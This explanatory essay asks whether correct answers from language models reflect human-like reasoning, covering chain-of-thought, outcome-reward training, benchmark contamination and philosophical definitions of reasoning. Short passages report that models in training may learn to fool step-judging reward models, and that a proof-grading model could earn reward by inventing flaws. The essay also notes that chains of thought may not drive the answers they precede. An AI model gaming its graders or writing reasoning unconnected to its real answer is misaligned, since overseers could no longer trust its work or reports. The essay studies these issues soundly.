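# Whether correct AI answers show human-like reasoning, and what "reasoning" means

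## What is being asked when a model gets the answer right?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Since 2024, companies have trained them to work through problems in mathematics, science and programming. The models now answer most standard test questions correctly and have proved theorems that no person had proved. Researchers still disagree on what a correct answer reveals about how the model reached it. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they mean different things when they ask whether a model reasons.

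### From the next token to the reasoning model

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. "The" is usually one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. Developers begin with a neural network, a very large web of adjustable numerical connections, and train it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token from the tokens before it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that this training objective is one of the few things about these systems that people understand well, because people wrote it. The billions of connection strengths that training produces are not as well understood.

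To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes through the model. Each pass allows only limited computation, so a model that has to state its result immediately has little room to work it out.

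A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its final answer, lets the model work through a problem in steps. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which placed a few solved problems before each new question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the solved problems showed only answers, the model answered 27. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The working helps because the model reads its own output on the next pass, so once it has written the 3, it only has to add 6. On a set of school word problems called GSM8K, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest models.

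In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, meaning a language model trained, rather than just prompted, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The name is a product category and doesn't settle whether the model reasons. On the AIME, a demanding mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

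The jump came from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's connections to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI gave few details, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in full in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model under training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program took the final answer from a marked place in each attempt and compared it with the known answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the simplest version of this scheme, in which a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the chain of thought between the right markers.

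What counts in the end is how an attempt did relative to the other attempts at the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Say that 4 of the 16 attempts end in the right answer, and leave the formatting reward aside. The mean is then 0.25. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training pushes the model towards the former and away from the latter. Over the whole run, accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

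### The reward goes to the answer

That formula doesn't include the steps. An attempt that reaches the right number through a mistake gets the same reward as a flawless one, and all its tokens are credited. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in a correct answer and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the answer by coincidence. That rate is low, but it comes from one early model on easy problems, before anyone was training models on the outcome.

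DeepSeek-AI deliberately did not constrain the model's reasoning steps, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back and wanted to leave it free to find others. One result was chains of thought that switched between English and Chinese. To make the successor, DeepSeek-R1, more readable, the company added training examples in a conversational, human style and a reward for staying in one language, and accepted slightly lower scores. If DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought seems strikingly human, that is partly because of this later training.

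Developers can also reward the steps, which is called a process reward, as opposed to an outcome reward. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the usual reason for caution, that the judge of the steps is itself a trained model, which may be biased and which the model in training may learn to fool. A check against a known final answer is much harder to fool, but it is useless for proofs, where there may be no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model on grades for entire proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small gaps, and 0 for a broken one. The grading model could earn its own full reward by giving the right grade while inventing flaws to justify it, so they had to train another model to check the flaws it reported. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the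 best human score was 90. The grades still apply only to the written proof, not to the computation that produced it.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding correct answers teaches a model to use its chain of thought. They trained a model with three billion parameters on 40 kinds of task, cut its chains of thought short at every point, and measured how committed the model already was to its answer. On 19 of the tasks, the chain mattered less after training than before. It reliably mattered more only on tasks where accuracy had risen by over 50 percentage points. A model this small is a poor guide to the largest systems, but the result is consistent with a reward that depends only on the final answer, since the model can get the reward whether or not it relies on the steps.

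### The pupil with the answer key

Most claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks. A benchmark, such as the AIME or GSM8K, is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to score models. Scoring often works like the reward described above, by comparing a final answer with a stored one. This takes little effort and leaves little room for the marker's judgment, but it can produce scores that are too high or too low.

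A pupil who cannot add could score 100% on an arithmetic test by memorizing the answer key. If her teacher concluded from the score that she can add, cognitive scientists would say that the teacher had mistaken performance for competence. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, such as its score on a test. Competence is the general ability that the test is meant to measure. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that every comparison of people with machines should use it.

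A language model's training text may contain the answer key to the test it is given. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs for models to repair. OpenAI, which had released it, stopped using it in February 2026. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce, for certain tasks, either the original programmer's repair or exact details of the problem statement. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it, so the score no longer measured the skill at repairing bugs that it was built to measure. The models had not necessarily copied the repairs. OpenAI notes that students who see the questions and solutions before a test do better even when they don't memorise them.

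The same audit also found the opposite fault: tests that rejected working repairs. OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59% of them had such tests. This can happen in mathematics too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model may solve a problem correctly but get no credit because it wrote the answer in an unexpected format.

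A model can score well on a test without having the ability being tested, or score badly despite having it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, connect these errors to two biases. Anthropomorphism is seeing human traits in a machine too readily. Anthropocentric bias is dismissing a machine's ability because the machine doesn't exercise it in a recognisably human way, or holding the machine to standards that people would fail too. Researchers can build anthropocentric bias into an experiment without noticing, for instance by giving human participants instructions and practice rounds but giving the model only the question.

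*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable as a measure of general competence, and that researchers should rely on deliberately awkward questions and on inspecting the model's internals. Most of its evidence is older than today's reasoning models, but a score on fixed questions still can't, by itself, show whether a model worked out the answers or had memorized them.

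### Correct, general, human

Suppose a model is given 36 + 59 and answers 95. One can ask whether the answer is correct, whether the procedure that produced it also works for sums that are new to the model, and whether a person would have solved the problem the same way.

A method can be correct, general or human-like without being all three. A pocket calculator gets the right answer by a general procedure, but people don't add by switching transistors. A pupil who memorises the answer key also gets the right answers, and memorising is a human way to learn, but it won't help her on the next test. A child who forgets to carry the 1 follows a recognisably human procedure and gets the wrong answer.

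People tend to confuse these three questions in public argument. For Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), a reporter asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether one of its models had needed outside help with a celebrated proof. He replied that the whole point was that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was just as impressed by the proof, but told the reporter that most of the time such models probably don't learn the algorithm a problem calls for. Bubeck was talking about whether the model reasons like a person, and Kambhampati about whether such models learn methods that work generally. Neither disputes that the proof is correct, and more correct proofs would not by themselves show which of them is right.

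Which question matters depends on what the answer is for. If a program can check each proof line by line, a mathematician can use the proof and ignore how it was produced. If nobody checks the answers, the user needs a method that works in general. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason", so that you can trust the system. That reason need not be a human one, and in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell treats AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human workings. Whether models resemble people interests psychologists, and it also matters to users, who bring expectations from human life. Someone who can add 36 and 59 can nearly always add 37 and 59, but users can safely assume the same of a machine only if it resembles people in the relevant respect.

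### Three senses of "human-like"

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision in the 1970s, left a scheme for specifying that respect. He held that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and how it represents the information, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. The sum above could be done by a pupil who adds in columns or by a program that has stored the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, ten thousand entries in all.

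| Marr's level | Pupil adding in columns | Program with a stored table | Matching sense of "human-like" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational: what? | 36 + 59 = 95 | 36 + 59 = 95 | Same answers and errors |
| Algorithmic: by what procedure? | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Go to row 36, column 59; read off 95 | Same procedure |
| Implementation: in what physical form? | Brain, hand, pencil | Memory chip | Same mechanism |

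A pupil who can add and a table of sums give the same answers on any test with numbers below 100. Only the pupil can do 136 + 59, because the table does not contain it. Their mistakes and speed can also differ. A pupil who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, a mistake there is no particular reason to expect from the table. Sums with a carry are likely to take the pupil longer, while the table returns every entry equally fast. Psychologists have long used errors and response times to infer mental procedures, and Ku and colleagues recommend the same approach for language models.

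Human procedure isn't a single thing, either. Plenty of adults would work out 36 + 60 = 96 and take away 1. If they slip, they answer 96 or 97, never 85. A claim that a model adds "like a person" therefore has to say like which person. (Researchers have traced this very sum through one language model, and the route was not the column method it described when asked.)

Language models are trained to predict text, so even agreement at the computational level needs checking. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when it was 29. This is presumably because 30 is more common in writing, which would not affect a system that counts. "It computes the number of letters" was therefore an approximate description of GPT-4 that fit some lists much better than others.

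Likeness of mechanism is the most demanding sense, and no language model could meet it literally, since chips are not brain cells. The useful question is whether the parts inside a model divide up the work as parts of a brain do. People often report evidence for one sense as if it covered the others. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* (2025) describes experiments in which the problems that took people longest were also the ones on which reasoning models wrote the most tokens, and presents this as a human-like approach to thinking. The resemblance in behaviour is real, but the researchers say they don't yet know whether the models represent the problems as the brain does.

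Learning more requires examining the model's internals. Van Duijn and colleagues rank the available evidence by how directly it bears on how a model reaches its answer. Test answers are the weakest evidence, followed by signs that the model encodes the relevant information, and then by experiments that alter this information and check whether the answer changes. Such experiments are scarce because they require access to a model's internal connections. Companies seldom grant this access for their best systems, so most outside researchers have had to work with small models and narrow tasks.

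## What do researchers and philosophers mean by "reasoning"?

Suppose researchers look inside a model and find that it carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59. Some people would conclude that the model reasons. Others would point out that a pocket calculator carries the 1 too. Both groups could accept the finding and still disagree, because they use "reasoning" to mean different things.

The closest thing to a count of researchers' opinions on reasoning is a survey about intelligence. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked people in language processing, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields what makes a system intelligent. They received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Reasoning, which they glossed as logical inference, was one of the ten criteria they analysed. Of the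 respondents, 83% chose it as relevant to intelligence, and 59% said current language models lacked it, more than for any other criterion. About 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent, including 56% of students and 23% of senior researchers.

These figures are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. Respondents who left a box empty did not necessarily think models had that ability. For example, 47% left the box for "embodiment" empty, although ChatGPT has no body. The respondents were volunteers, mostly academics in Europe and North America, who answered a few months after OpenAI introduced o1. Højer and colleagues also warn that respondents may have meant different things by "reasoning", and think the word deserves its own survey.

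### Writing that improves the answer

Engineers mostly use "reasoning" for an observable behavior in which a model writes intermediate text and gives better answers. The usage owes a lot to Wei and colleagues, who put "elicits reasoning" in the title of their paper on chains of thought. At the end of the paper, they wrote that a chain of thought emulates human thinking, but they left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

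Even in this modest sense, the claim that a model reasons can be false, because the text has to help the model reach its answer. Wei and colleagues tested this on school word problems. In one variation, the model wrote only a row of dots before its answer, as many as there were characters in the equation it needed. That gave it extra passes but no words, and it did about as well as with no chain of thought. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either. For that model, the benefit came from what the steps contained and from writing them before the answer.

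Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, traces how the papers that followed used the word "reasoning". One of them called language models "zero-shot reasoners" because the models could write out steps without seeing solved examples. Højer concludes that "reasoning" had by then come to describe the format of a model's output rather than a logical process.

Engineers can use "reasoning" as the name for a technique in which a model writes out steps without much harm, though users may read more into the word. As a definition, written steps are too narrow, because someone can work out a chess move without writing anything. They are also too broad, because a model could write plausible steps that have no bearing on its answer.

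### Drawing conclusions and searching for them

A broader definition doesn't require writing. The AI researcher Ross Taylor describes reasoning as "drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations". Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, adopts this description in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025). He wants a definition that covers both what people do and what future machines will do. He compares human reasoning to the flapping of birds' wings, which early inventors tried to copy before aeroplanes flew without it.

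*Beyond Accuracy* (2024), a survey of research on how language models reason, defines reasoning in nearly the same way, as drawing conclusions from available information. It also distinguishes reasoning performance, which is the outcome, from reasoning behaviour, which is what the system does to reach that outcome, including its underlying mechanisms. Two systems with equal scores can therefore differ in their reasoning behaviour.

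This definition is too broad. If "conclusion" is understood loosely, a thermostat that registers 17 degrees and turns on the heating has drawn a conclusion from an observation.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, narrow it down by requiring a search. They find the idea in John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly it has to look for others that connect them, and that this is what we call reasoning. In their version, a system starts from a problem $x$ and passes through a series of states:

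$$s_1 = f_1(x), \qquad s_t = f_t(s_{t-1}), \qquad \text{stopping at the first } k \text{ for which } H(x, s_k) = 1$$

Each $f_t$ is a step, and $H$ tests whether the system has reached its goal. The definition requires that the system choose each step based on its current state, and that the number of steps not be fixed in advance. Someone lost in a maze, for example, chooses each turn based on where she is and stops when she gets out. A recipe that always follows the same five steps doesn't meet this definition.

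By this definition, a language model needs its chain of thought to reason, because a single pass through the network can't run longer for a harder problem. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that an idealised model which writes $t$ tokens can carry out any computation of $t$ steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. They favour written steps because an observer can check them, but they don't claim that reasoning has to be visible. They point out that Stephen Hawking lost his speech without losing his ability to reason.

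They distinguish reasoning from memorisation, which is reproducing previously seen text, and from what they call comprehension, which is answering from learned associations. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question: "Sammy wants to go where the people are. Where might he go?" A model can pick "populated areas" just from the association between "people" and "populated".

The same question can require reasoning from one solver but not another. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to search for a way to solve the fourth, but Nwadike and colleagues suggest that after ten thousand, it may complete the next one much as a musician plays a familiar scale. If they are right, nobody can call a benchmark a reasoning test without knowing what the model saw in training.

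### Following rules exactly

The most precise definition on offer makes no mention of search. Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *What is AI Reasoning?*, define reasoning as a process of choosing and applying rules, which act on what the system already holds and on new evidence. At step $t$ the reasoner is in a state

$$S_t = \langle B_t, E_t, R_t \rangle$$

where $B_t$ stands for its current beliefs, $E_t$ for the evidence it has received from outside so far, and $R_t$ for the rules it currently has. A "belief" here is just an intermediate result that the system has produced or started with, and the word implies nothing about a mind. To get to the next state, the reasoner takes in any new evidence and applies two rules from the set it already has:

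$$B_t = r^L(B_{t-1}, E_t), \qquad R_t = r^M(R_{t-1}, B_t, E_t)$$

The local rule $r^L$ updates the beliefs, and the meta rule $r^M$ updates the rules, which allows a system to learn as it goes along. If the rules don't need to change, $r^M$ returns them unchanged. Reasoning consists of repeating these steps, provided that every belief after the starting point results from applying a rule.

For example, a pupil who adds 36 and 59 in columns starts with the two numbers as her evidence and applies rules that stay the same throughout. One rule takes her from the 6 and the 9 to the belief "write 5, carry 1". Another takes her from the carried 1, the 3 and the 5 to a 9, so she ends with 95.

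Lawrence and Maasch call a step valid if it comes from applying a rule that the reasoner has. They call it sound if, in addition, the beliefs, rules and evidence behind it are true by some outside standard. Imagine a pupil who has learned to add in columns without ever carrying, and who does this faithfully. He answers 85, by a valid process with a false rule. A classmate who knows about carrying but forgets to do it also answers 85, and her process is invalid, because she didn't apply the rule she had. Someone who guesses 95 is right without having reasoned at all. Whether the process was valid and whether it succeeded are separate questions, and the answer on the page settles only the latter. (For systems that talk like reasoners but lack a valid process inside, they coined the term "reasoning zombies".)

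In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, an earlier and longer version of the paper, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) describe how strictly a reasoner must carry out a rule: "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". They are much less strict about how it chooses the rule. Its process remains valid even if it chooses badly or at random.

Lawrence and Maasch's definition is broad, as their own examples show. A program that answers "4" to every question meets it, though they say it does so "vacuously". So does a simple program that predicts each word from a count of which words followed which in some text. Its rules are probability formulas, and it applies them exactly, whether or not the sentence it produces is true. Lawrence and Maasch accept both results and say the important question is whether the rules suit the purpose. They leave open whether reasoning models reason.

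That is hard to reconcile with their advice that researchers and marketing departments should reserve the word "reasoning" for processes that meet the standard. A language model also carries out the calculations its program specifies, so if those calculations count as the rules, it can hardly fail to meet the standard. The definition excludes a process only when someone has specified the rules, such as those of column addition, and asked whether the model applies them.

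Lawrence and Maasch reject defining reasoning as search because a program with only one possible move at each point applies rules without searching. They quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, who observed in 1983 that one can describe the same theorem-proving program as searching, since it tries out paths until one reaches the theorem, or as reasoning, since each statement it adds follows logically from earlier ones. Researchers haven't settled this. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that Lawrence and Maasch cite, 44.7% of respondents agreed that reasoning involves a search process.

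### Someone who draws the conclusion

Philosophers have mostly wanted to know how reasoning differs from one thought simply causing another. In an example from Broome (2016), *Responses*, you see the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop, and this reminds you that a building stood there long ago. One belief has caused another, but you haven't reasoned from the first to the second.

John Broome holds that reasoning is operating on the contents of your attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, by following a rule. Lawrence and Maasch, who cite him, give an account that sounds similar, but Broome has a stricter view of what following a rule requires. The rule has to guide you by setting a standard that you could fail to meet, and behaving as it prescribes isn't enough.

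He imagines a pupil who answers 1004 when asked for 1000 + 2. If she is picking a number at random, she has nothing to check. If she believes that arithmetic determines the answer, 1004 seems right to her, but she also recognises that she might be wrong and that it would make sense to check. But if she follows the rule as she understands it, how could she ever break it? Broome replies that a person who adds up a long column of figures several times will tend to settle on one answer. That answer sets her standard, even if she understands addition in an unusual way, so a slip on one occasion is a mistake by that standard.

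Broome's account is hard to apply to a language model because one of its requirements is that the answer seem right to the reasoner. Reasoning models often write that they are going to check their work, and anyone can run a model on the same sum a hundred times to see which answer it gives most often, but counting answers can't show whether one seems right to the model.

Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, adds what he calls the Taking Condition: to infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) gives the example of lost keys that are either in your bag or in your jacket. They aren't in your jacket, so you conclude that they are in your bag. According to Boghossian, you conclude this because you take the other two facts to support it. *Delimiting the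 Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) contrasts this with a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think of all the suffering in the world. The content of the first thought triggers the second, but he doesn't base his belief that there is suffering on the fact that he is having fun.

McHugh and Way object that the condition demands too much, since small children and animals seem to reason but probably lack the concept of one thing's supporting another. The condition also risks an infinite regress. Suppose that taking is the belief that the premises support the conclusion. That belief should be rational too, and if you reached it by inference, that inference needed its own taking, and so on. Treating the belief as another premise doesn't help, since you would then have to take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion. Smithies, in *Inference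 Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

Boghossian answers that taking is often tacit, and that in basic cases it comes from an immediate intuition rather than another inference. It also doesn't need a further inference to work, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to his left acts on that intention without reasoning from it. This answers the regress objection better than the objection about children. If taking can be tacit in someone who could not entertain the thought that the premises support the conclusion, it is hard to distinguish from a simple disposition to draw the conclusion, which is close to what Broome thought was essential to reasoning.

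Boghossian excludes calculators and computers from reasoning because nobody holds a machine responsible for reasoning badly, although people may blame its designers, builders or users. He says he is stipulating the notion of inference that interests him, the one that matters for judging how rational a person is. He allows that a looser notion, in which one state leads to another because of its content, may fit what machines and animals do. His exclusion therefore doesn't depend on what happens inside a language model, and better performance by models wouldn't overturn it.

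### How people do it

Psychologists have been more interested in how people actually reach conclusions. The best-known scheme, Daniel Kahneman's, divides thinking into two systems. You use System 1, which is quick and automatic, to see that one object is further away than another, and System 2, which takes effort and attention, to check a complicated argument. Writers on AI often compare a long chain of thought to System 2.

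The comparison is based on time and effort, which are poor indicators of whether somebody is reasoning. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes waking up, remembering that it rained in the night and concluding that the streets are wet. He draws the conclusion consciously, and it affects which shoes he puts on, but drawing it takes hardly any effort. He calls this "System 1.5" and counts it as reasoning.

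Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models proposes that people reason by imagining situations, without applying the rules of formal logic. If you hear that the fork is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the glass, you picture the three in a row and see that the fork is to the left of the glass. Problems get harder when the premises allow several arrangements, and people go wrong when they overlook one. If Johnson-Laird is right, a machine that works through formal rules of logic may be an excellent reasoner without following a human-like procedure. His theory wouldn't refute Lawrence and Maasch, whose "rules" are broad enough to include building a picture and reading a conclusion off it.

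Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason mainly to produce reasons that will persuade or satisfy others, and to judge the reasons others give them. In their view, many conclusions come from intuition, and the reasons come afterward. They use this to explain why people are so good at defending what they already believe, and why a group that argues about a logic puzzle often does better than its members do alone. If they are right, people often do what language models are commonly criticized for, which is settling on an answer and then giving a justification that doesn't show how they reached it.

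### One multiplication, four systems

The definitions are easiest to compare on a single task, such as multiplying 7 by 8. A pocket calculator, a theorem prover, a person who learned her tables at school and a reasoning model all answer 56, but they use different methods. The calculator runs a built-in routine. The theorem prover, a program that derives statements from axioms by rules of logic, looks for a derivation of 7 × 8 = 56. The person answers at once, out of habit. The reasoning model writes a few lines, perhaps that 7 × 8 is 7 × 4 doubled, and then gives the answer.

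| What reasoning requires | Calculator | Theorem prover | Woman answering by habit | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate text that improves the answer | No | No, its formal steps are themselves the product | No | Yes, if the text helps |
| Conclusions drawn from observations | Yes, read loosely | Yes | Not if she only recalls it | Yes |
| Search with no fixed number of steps | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the written steps guide it |
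| Exact application of rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, if looking up a memory is a rule | Depends which rules |
| Following a rule that sets a standard for the reasoner | No | No | Not if the answer just comes to her | Only if it has beliefs |
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion | No | No | Not if the answer just comes to her | No, machines are excluded |
| Slow, effortful thought | No | No | No | Only by analogy |
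| Giving reasons to others | No | It prints a proof but persuades nobody on purpose | Not until someone asks her why | In form, at least |

Some of these entries are debatable, but no system gets the same verdict under every definition. The theorem prover gives the strongest guarantee that its conclusion follows, yet the philosophers' definitions exclude it. The woman is the only human in the table, but she hardly reasons here by anyone's definition, although she could work out 7 × 8 if she had to. Her performance here is weak evidence of her competence, and the same is true of a model that recalls one answer but could work out another.

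### Which disagreements are only about the word

Boghossian says that calculators don't infer, while Lawrence and Maasch count any hard-coded procedure as reasoning. Their dispute is verbal, since they don't disagree about how calculators work or whether anyone should blame one for a wrong answer, and it goes away once each side says what it means. The same is true of much of the argument between Lambert, who wants "reasoning" to be broad enough to cover future machines, and philosophers who are interested in responsible thinkers. It is also true of the question of whether a procedure that never searches counts as reasoning.

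Other disagreements can remain after people agree on a definition. Suppose everyone defines reasoning as the exact application of rules, and the rules are those of addition. A model may carry correctly for numbers of any length it has room to write, or it may do well on lengths common in its training text and go wrong on others. People may disagree about which is true of a given model, and experiments can show that one view is wrong. If everyone instead defined reasoning as search, the open questions would be whether the model takes more steps because the problem needs them, and whether it stops because it has reached the goal.

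Under Broome's definition, the disagreement is about whether a language model has beliefs and whether its answers can seem right to it, not about the word "reasoning". There is no agreed test to settle it.

Definitions of reasoning also differ on how to treat failure. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that a model's individual failures can't prove that it doesn't reason, since people fail as well. This follows from his definition, because a system that sometimes draws conclusions from observations has shown that it can. Lawrence and Maasch require that a rule be carried out exactly every time, so a single error in execution counts against the process. By that standard, a careful accountant who makes one mistake in every thousand sums would fall short, though Lawrence and Maasch say that they make no claims about natural intelligence. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it also matters in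 practice, because someone choosing a system to calculate drug doses may care less about whether it can reason than about whether it ever makes a mistake.

### The argument that models only match patterns

Højer thinks that choosing a definition of reasoning settles the matter, and that models don't meet it. He observes that most definitions involve thinking logically and systematically. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function $\kappa$ that assigns to each text $x$ a probability $\kappa(y \mid x)$ for every possible next token $y$. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current text.

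If such a system were logical, then changing a text in ways that don't affect its logic shouldn't affect what comes next. Højer turns this into two measures. Let $t$ be a change that preserves the logic, and let $y$ be a conclusion that follows from $x$. Then

$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\, \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $V$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Say the text is "All cats are animals. Tom is a cat. So Tom is an", and the model gives "animal" a probability of 0.98. Change Tom to Olga, and the probability drops to 0.90. If the rest goes to a single wrong word both times, the distance between the two sets is 0.08, so $\varepsilon$ can be no smaller than that, and $\delta$ can be no smaller than 0.10. For a system that applied the rule exactly, both would be zero.

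Højer argues that developers train models to reproduce the statistics of text, and that nothing in that training forces $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ to zero. He attributes any logic in the output to regularities in the data. He concludes that language models are statistical pattern matchers and not genuine reasoners, and proposes replacing "reasoning" with "inference", which he considers free of psychological overtones.

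But a statistical description of a system doesn't exclude a rule at another level. A pocket calculator can also be described as a Markov kernel. Given "36 + 59 =", it assigns a probability of 1 to "95" and 0 to everything else, and it is still correct to say that the calculator adds. Any device with a finite memory that outputs one symbol after another fits Højer's scheme, so fitting it can't show that a device follows no rule. In terms of Marr's levels, the kernel specifies which outputs go with which inputs, but not the procedure that connects them.

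Lawrence and Maasch make the related point that the choice between rule-based systems and learned, probabilistic ones is a false dichotomy, because a system can learn rules from data. Lambert's retort in Interconnects that "humans are just pattern matching too" is less helpful. He accuses the critics of a double standard, but his claim would be just as true if neither people nor models reasoned.

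The reply shows only that a model could follow a rule. Højer is right that next-token training doesn't guarantee that it will. His account of the training objective leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, but that doesn't guarantee it either, since a general rule is seldom the only way to earn the reward. Researchers can investigate whether a particular model has learned such a rule by testing it on altered problems or examining its internals. Højer reports no measurements of his own, only a plan to train small models on artificial data whose logic he controls. He also says that measures like his would show only how stable the kernel is. If a model passed them for every name and every rule of logic, and researchers found the rule at work inside it, anyone who still refused to call this reasoning would need a further requirement, such as Broome's beliefs or Boghossian's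 responsibility.

Using the word "inference" instead may not help much. In machine learning it usually means running a trained model, and in statistics it means generalising from a sample. Boghossian uses it for the very thing he thinks machines can't do.

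## What does the word "reasoning" convey to the public?

Researchers can ask each other which sense of "reasoning" they mean, but somebody who opens a chatbot and sees "Thinking" above a few lines of text has only the everyday sense to rely on. Critics have worried since long before language models that everyday words lead people to expect too much of a program.

### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to programmers giving parts of their programs names such as GOAL and UNDERSTAND, which he called "wishful mnemonics". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) retells his argument. A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to demonstrate, and McDermott thought the programmer himself was the person most likely to be misled. He recommended that the programmer use a meaningless name, such as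 G0034, and then see whether he could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

Renaming a procedure doesn't change what it does, so good evidence that it understands should be just as convincing under a new name. For example, some language models have a setting called "enable_thinking", which makes them write more text before they answer. If the developers had called it G0034, they could still report that it lengthens the text and often improves the answer, but they would need further evidence to say that the model thinks.

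### One word for two audiences

McDermott wrote for people who knew what the names stood for. LaCroix and colleagues argue that AI's vocabulary does more damage now because it reaches people who don't. Many words have several related meanings, which linguists call polysemy, and this is usually harmless. LaCroix and colleagues call it strategic when a speaker gains from conveying two meanings but can still deny one of them. Suppose a company announces that its new model is better at reasoning. Customers may think the model thinks things through as they do. If a critic objects, the company can answer that it only meant the model scores higher on benchmarks.

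They call this practice "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". A speaker can do it without intending to deceive, if the speaker could foresee the misunderstanding and could have chosen another word. So they aren't satisfied by the caveat at the end of Wei and colleagues' paper on chains of thought, because most people who hear the word "reasoning" will never read that caveat.

Applied strictly, this standard would rule out many ordinary scientific terms. Physicists use "work" and statisticians use "significant" in senses that laypeople predictably misunderstand. LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences often take everyday words and give them more precise meanings. They worry about misunderstandings that do harm, as when people drew social lessons from Darwinian talk of "fitness". Whether "reasoning" does similar harm depends on what people infer from the word and what they do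 as a result. LaCroix and colleagues give many examples of how researchers and companies use such words, but they don't measure how the public understands them.

### The case against "reasoning" and "thinking"

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attack on the vocabulary in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They want researchers to stop calling the chain of thought "reasoning" or "thinking" and to call it "intermediate tokens" or a "derivational trace" instead. They say that nobody has good grounds for assuming that the text leads logically to the answer. Their case doesn't depend on whether the text resembles human thought, which they consider hard to pin down.

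Kambhampati and colleagues give the "aha moment" as one example. DeepSeek-AI reported that its model had written "aha" in the middle of a chain of thought, and presented this as an impressive result. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in her mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that nothing comparable can have changed in the model, because the only difference between one pass and the next is that the text is one token longer. They suggest that models write such things because they learned from people's writing. This argument isn't quite conclusive, since a model could have computed something new just before it wrote "aha", though the word alone doesn't show that it did.

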